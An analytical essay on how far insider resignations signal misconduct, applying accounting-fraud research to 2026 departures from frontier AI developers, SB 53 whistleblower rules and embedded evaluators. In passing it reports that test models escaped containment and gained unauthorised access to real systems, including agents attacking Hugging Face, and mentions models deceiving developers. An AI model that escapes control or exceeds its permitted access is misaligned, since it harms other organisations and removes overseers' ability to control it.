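Requiring both exits raises the chance that an alarm is right by only about two percentage points, and misses more than 95 per cent of the restatements. Starting from a 3 per cent chance of a restatement, an outsider would need four independent signals as strong as a change of auditor, or sixteen as weak as a surprise director departure, to think a restatement more likely than not. A specific account from a former employee, of the kind Theranos's laboratory staff could have given, would be stronger evidence than all sixteen departures combined.

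Real exits are seldom independent. Suppose that a chief executive leaves after a quarrel over strategy and two directors who were close to them follow. With invented ratios of 1.5 for the chief executive and 1.25 for each director, multiplying gives 2.3. But if those directors would have followed at an honest company just as surely as at a dishonest one, their exits add nothing, and the correct ratio is still 1.5. The general rule is:

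combined ratio = ratio for the first exit × ratio for the second, given that the first has happened

The same mistake is possible across companies. KPMG resigned from the shoe company Skechers as well as Herbalife in April 2013. An analyst who saw both sudden resignations might have suspected a wave of bad accounts in Los Angeles, but London's crime explained both. A director who takes a government post may also have to leave several boards at once, for reasons unrelated to any of the companies. Fahlenbrach and colleagues checked a random selection of their cases and found that this was very rare.

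Exits are closest to independent when the people leaving had different information and separate reasons. A finance chief and an audit firm that leave six months apart, without a shared dispute, would deserve more attention than five directors who resign on the same afternoon. Both may still be reacting to a failing business, so an outsider should first adjust the weight given to each exit for the company's visible results, then multiply the adjusted weights.

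## Which findings apply to frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the late summer and autumn of 2026, several of their employees publicly quit over safety concerns, and many people saw their exits as a warning. Most research on insider exits concerns false financial accounts, injuries and ordinary breaches of the law, so it applies to AI safety only where similar conditions hold.

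### Three departures in five weeks

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models under test had broken out and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In the most serious case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

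Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, and added that "this is not about one particular company".

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake.

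Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about Coxon. Two Anthropic employees agreed with much of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees' concern increases with seniority (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

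David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained his resignation in an *Atlantic* essay on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

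Anyone who treats these resignations as evidence of misconduct at a particular company relies on five premises:

1. The people who leave know about the conduct in question.
2. Their leaving is unusual compared with normal turnover.
3. There is a recorded outcome for the exits to predict.
4. Outsiders roughly know the base rate of that outcome.
5. Outsiders can trust the reasons that leavers give.

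### What the leavers know

Robinson is the strongest example of a leaver likely to know about any misconduct, because whoever leads the writing of a safety report should know which tests the company ran and what it left out. The job resembles a finance chief's. In both jobs, the person prepares a document that the public relies on, and a company that wanted to mislead people would need that person's help or inattention.

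However, Robinson's public criticism makes little use of inside knowledge. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error and that this "guarantees periodic failures". He pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which was already public, so a well-informed outsider could have made the same argument.

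As a pretraining researcher, Coxon would have known how fast Anthropic was moving and how his colleagues felt about it, but not necessarily the results of safety tests or how well the company guards its systems. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". This is an inference from the pressure, and a specific example of Anthropic cutting corners would have been stronger evidence.

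His belief that AI could be catastrophic also doesn't distinguish him from people who stayed. Hubinger shared it and kept his job. They seem to have disagreed about whether working at Anthropic makes things better or worse. If staff at careful and careless developers have the same fears, a resignation over those fears is about as likely at either, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Former Theranos laboratory staff could have contradicted specific claims the company made. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a tester who knew that a published safety report described a test the company never ran, or omitted a result that would have delayed a launch. Neither Coxon nor Robinson alleges anything of that kind in the public statements quoted here. The small share of staff who work on testing, security and release decisions are the most likely to have such evidence.

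### Whether their leaving is unusual

Ordinary ambition does not easily explain Coxon's timing. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, and Nolan reported that it hoped to list as early as mid-October at a value that could approach $2 trillion. Mills reports that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. Someone who merely wanted a change would have had a strong reason to wait a few months. His exit was what Fahlenbrach and colleagues, in their work on directors, called a surprise departure.

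Coxon gave up money, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote but much weaker evidence that he had seen something the public had not.

Future exits from Anthropic will be harder to interpret because staff are becoming free to sell their shares. According to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, they could sell 10 per cent on the first day of trading, 19 November. As they become able to sell more, some will retire early, start companies or take a year off. A rise in departures in 2027 would be normal for a company whose staff have just become rich. Enron's prepared answer in 2001 also attributed some exits to wealth.

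Nobody outside the developers knows what normal turnover is. Bot Mutiny quotes Robinson's remark that, after three and a half years, he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. That may sound like a company that cannot keep its staff, but growth alone could produce it. If a company doubles its headcount every year and nobody ever leaves, the share of staff who have been there for at least three and a half years is:

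1 ÷ 2^3.5 ≈ 9 per cent

Public resignations are also a small and unrepresentative sample of departures. A hypothetical developer with 2,000 researchers and 10 per cent annual turnover would lose nearly four a week. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press, while most leavers get no coverage.

Researchers could do better by using online career profiles to compare safety staff with other researchers at the same company in the same months, as Shen compared accountants with human resources staff after restatements. But safety teams are small, so their departures can double by chance. A team of 40 that normally loses 10 per cent of its members a year will lose four on average, but it will lose eight or more by chance in about one year in 24. If six developers each had such a team, at least one team would lose eight or more by chance in more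 than one year in five.

The three departures of 2026 should not count as three independent signals. All followed the same incidents, and Benton wrote that Coxon's resignation had prompted a fuller explanation of an exit two weeks earlier. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. TechCrunch reported no connection between those dismissals and Robinson's resignation, so counting them with his exit would inflate the total without strengthening the evidence of misconduct.

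### What there is to predict

Testing whether insider exits predict misconduct requires an outcome recorded the same way at every company. Accounting researchers can use restatements and enforcement releases. AI safety researchers have had few equivalents, though this is changing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Violations of the act would be a reasonable equivalent of enforcement releases. Incident reports would be a looser measure of misconduct, like restatements, because a company can have an incident without breaking any rule.

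The definitions of a reportable incident leave gaps. A model escaping its developer's control is reportable if somebody dies or is injured. If a model breaks into another company's computers and only damages them, the incident may not be reportable unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers also report on themselves, so the record will depend partly on how candid they are.

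Much of what the leavers object to, such as racing rivals, is lawful. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt model development if it could not control the risks. Openly withdrawing a voluntary promise is not misconduct as defined here, although someone might sensibly resign over it. SB 53 gives such promises some force by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks until they change them, and to publish any new version with a justification within 30 days of the change.

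Coxon and Benton fear that AI systems will escape human control and may kill everyone. Researchers could never collect data on this outcome, the most important one, because they could not compare companies before and after it.

Even the outcomes that exist pose a timing problem. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The suit is a formal allegation, so it counts as misconduct under the definition used here, and a study could record Robinson's exit as preceding misconduct by six weeks. But the attack had happened in July, and he cited it as a reason for leaving, so his resignation resembles those of finance chiefs who leave after a restatement.

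Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the company had put products ahead of safety. The attack on Hugging Face came 26 months later, so a study that followed companies for only one year after an exit would count his resignation as a false alarm. It would do the same with Lochridge's dismissal from OceanGate.

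### How common the outcome is

The base rate of trouble at AI developers depends on the definition even more than the base rate of fraud does. If trouble means any unauthorised break-in by a model under test, both OpenAI and Anthropic had one in a single summer, and Marks wrote of similar incidents at "multiple developers". When nearly every company has the problem, an insider's exit can hardly raise the estimated probability that a particular company has it.

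If trouble means a catastrophe, the record is empty. Six developers over three years give only 18 company-years. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 15 per cent per company per year, there would have been a one in twenty chance of getting through those 18 company-years without one:

(1 − 0.15)^18 ≈ 5 per cent

A clean record over so short a period therefore rules out very little.

Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is in the same range. These are opinions about AI as a whole, and nobody has shown how to divide them among companies, so an outsider cannot use them as the starting probability that one developer is behaving badly.

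A more useful base rate may come from narrower events that happen often enough to count, such as corrections to safety reports or breaches of a company's own testing rules. Even then, six companies would have so few cases that a study would take many years to distinguish a likelihood ratio of 1.5 from 1.

### Whether to trust the reasons

Researchers who quit AI developers often explain their reasons at length, unlike the directors and executives whom Eckstein and Granov studied. Robinson wrote an essay, and Coxon gave several interviews. Current colleagues backed up some of Coxon's claims, although they had no obvious financial reason to do so shortly before a listing.

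Silence is harder to interpret, especially for people who left OpenAI before the middle of 2024. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing employees could lose vested equity if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the equity provision should not have been in its documents. Within days the company told former staff that it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and releasing them from it, except where the promise was mutual.

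An employee who left quietly under those terms may have had no complaint, or may have stayed silent about one to keep the equity. Silence became somewhat more informative after the terms were withdrawn. But departing employees still have confidentiality duties, as Theranos employees did, and these cover the details needed to check an accusation. Those duties may partly explain why people who resign talk more about culture and pressure than about particular tests.

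A leaver's next job can also affect what they say. Benton was about to join an organisation that evaluates AI developers. This doesn't make Benton's account false, and someone worried about safety might well choose such a job, but the job would be attractive whether or not Anthropic had done anything wrong.

An open letter by Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, has made resignations harder to interpret. In the letter, which the newsletter *Transformer* published on 8 October, Bengio (2026) urged everyone who prioritises safety to leave the frontier companies and argued that none of them is prepared to build AI safely. He also invited readers to help LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, and wrote that it lacked time "and people like you".

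Suppose, with invented figures, that 6 per cent of safety staff at a careless developer resign in protest each year, and 2 per cent at a careful one, so the likelihood ratio for one resignation is 3. If the letter persuades another 4 per cent to resign at both companies, the rates become 10 and 6 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. Outsiders then learn less about the company from each resignation, even though more people resign.

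That assumes the letter persuades equal numbers everywhere. It may have more effect on people who already have doubts, and a careless developer may have more of them. If the letter doubled both exit rates, from 6 and 2 per cent to 12 and 4 per cent, the ratio would still be 3. Outsiders could test this by comparing developers after the letter, since an appeal to all of them cannot by itself explain why one loses many more people than another.

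Some people have left AI developers over the general danger of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023, saying that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI and that Google had acted very responsibly. Counting his departure as evidence against Google would ignore the reason he gave.

### What California protects

SB 53 also gives some staff a protected way to speak up without resigning. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract to prevent such a report. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

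The protection covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson's job probably qualified, and Coxon's probably did not. Employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The act does not cover disclosures to newspapers or on social media, so it would not have protected what either man published. Other laws may help, including the SEC rule against using confidentiality agreements to stop reports of securities violations.

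Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and pass reports to directors and officers every quarter. Anonymity addresses one of the problems at OceanGate and Theranos, where people who complained had to give their names to the executives they were complaining about.

If the law works, outsiders may learn less from an exit, because someone who has reported a danger to the attorney general might leave without saying anything publicly. The attorney general is due to publish yearly summaries from 2027, but these will combine reports and remove identifying details. A subsequent investigation would be better evidence.

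Staff can also protest openly in groups. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Hirschman would have called this "voice", and the letter shows what the signatories want much more clearly than a count of resignations could.

### Which findings carry over

| Finding from other industries | Does it apply to AI safety? | Main reason |
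|---|---|---|
| One exit is weak evidence on average | Probably | People leave AI developers for many ordinary reasons |
| Surprise matters more than the number of exits | Probably | Ordinary motives rarely explain giving up valuable shares |
| Companies give bland reasons | Yes, for senior executives and directors | They face the same lawyers and the same filing rules |
| Losing experienced people does harm | Probably, by an unknown amount | Small teams hold knowledge that is hard to write down |
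| Likelihood ratios of 1.3 for directors and 2.8 for auditors | No | The people, the outcomes and the record-keeping all differ |
| A late or abrupt change of auditor is a bad sign | Only for the company's accounts | No auditor approves a model's safety |

The harm from lost expertise matters most in practice because it doesn't depend on why people left. Someone who spent two years building a test for deceptive behaviour will know which results to distrust, and a replacement may not. Moscelli and colleagues found that the loss of experienced hospital nurses was associated with a small rise in deaths. Losing experienced staff could do more harm at an AI developer that changes its models every few months, since written procedures go out of date quickly, but nobody has measured this.

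Bengio's appeal also depends on how much safety teams achieve. He grants that insiders have more information and resources than the public, but argues that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race and that their work sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. If safety teams achieve little, their members lose little by leaving and might do more elsewhere, but if they regularly catch dangerous faults, a successful appeal would make an incident more likely at the companies they left.

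Departures can also change how much the remaining staff say. The Italian provinces MacDonald studied lost protesters to emigration, and a developer could lose its internal critics in the same way. Coxon's exit had the opposite effect, at least briefly, because Hubinger and Marks responded by describing their own fears in public. In his letter, Bengio quotes Coxon's account of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among remaining staff, so those who stay are not necessarily content.

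The older findings apply almost unchanged to false financial reporting at a listed AI developer. If Anthropic's finance chief left abruptly, or its auditor resigned mid-audit, investors should give the news about as much weight as they would at any other large, fast-growing company. Such a departure would still be poor evidence about whether the company's models were safe.

### Which exits a listed developer must report

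Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026) and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in the year, went public in June. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have been listed for years.

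OpenAI is still private. It submitted a confidential draft registration in June without deciding when to list (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), and by September its timetable had slipped towards 2027, according to Nolan. Submitting a confidential draft does not require a company to file Form 8-K when people leave.

At Anthropic, the form now covers directors and senior officers, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. It would not have covered Coxon or Benton. It would cover the head of alignment research only if they were a named executive, and the SEC's November 2026 proposal would cut the number of named executives to two.

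Listing therefore requires Anthropic to announce the exits of people who run the business, but seldom of those who test its models. Even famous scientists at bigger companies may fall outside the rule. When Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left in late 2025 to start his own company, Meta did not have to report it on Form 8-K because he was not one of the officers the rule covers. A company may choose to report the loss of a whole safety team if it thinks investors would care, and one that has marketed itself as more careful than its rivals has some reason to think so.

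### Auditors and embedded evaluators

In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which brings AI developers closer to having something like an auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, describes giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compares them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

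| | Auditor of a listed company | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is there | The law requires an audit | The developer invited it |
| What it judges | Whether the accounts follow set standards | Questions within an agreed scope |
| What it publishes | A signed opinion in a set form | Its own reports |
| The company's control over the text | It cannot edit the opinion | Both developers can redact confidential details; OpenAI can also ask for delay |
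| Cost of missing a problem | Lawsuits and discipline by the PCAOB | Mainly a loss of reputation |
| Duty to report illegal acts | Federal law can require a report to the SEC | No equivalent specific to evaluators |

Auditors resign partly because they fear lawsuits. An evaluator that has signed no general opinion on safety faces much less of that risk, so it has a weaker reason to leave. It also has a reason to stay, since its work depends on access to frontier models, which only a few developers can offer.

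Independence rules are also weaker for AI evaluators than for auditors. American rules bar a partner in an audit firm from auditing accounts that cover a period when the partner worked for the client, but no similar law binds evaluators. METR will employ Benton, a recent member of Anthropic's safety team, while its staff examine Anthropic. Benton's knowledge would be useful in that work, and METR could avoid the conflict by assigning Benton elsewhere, but readers of its reports have to rely on METR's own policy to prevent the conflict.

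If METR withdrew from Anthropic, no rule specifically about evaluators would require the company to disclose it. The part of Form 8-K on departing auditors covers only the accountants who audit the financial statements. Another part requires a company to report when a material agreement made outside the ordinary course of business ends early and to briefly describe the circumstances, but it does not cover agreements that expire. Anthropic would have to decide whether its agreement with METR was material. Its lawyers could argue that losing an evaluator does not affect revenue, while investors who invested partly because of its reputation for safety might disagree.

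SB 53 offers a slower way to learn that an outside evaluator has left. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. Months after METR left, a reader could notice that it appeared in one report but not the next, but would not learn why. The requirement would apply to OpenAI whether or not it goes public.

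METR could also announce its own withdrawal. Evaluators can publish critical findings without leaving, so a withdrawal would probably mean there was a problem with the arrangement itself, such as a refusal of access or heavy redactions. It would be closer to Ernst & Young's letter to Super Micro than to Coxon's posts. If METR left one developer but stayed at the other, that would also be informative, because general pessimism about AI could not explain the difference.

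Nobody can yet measure how well an evaluator's resignation predicts misconduct, because no evaluator has had time to build up a record of resignations and what followed. Developers and evaluators could start such a record by copying the auditor rules. Each agreement could require both sides to announce an early exit within four business days, with the developer's account and the evaluator's reply. It could also let the evaluator say whether it got the access it was promised, without revealing confidential details.
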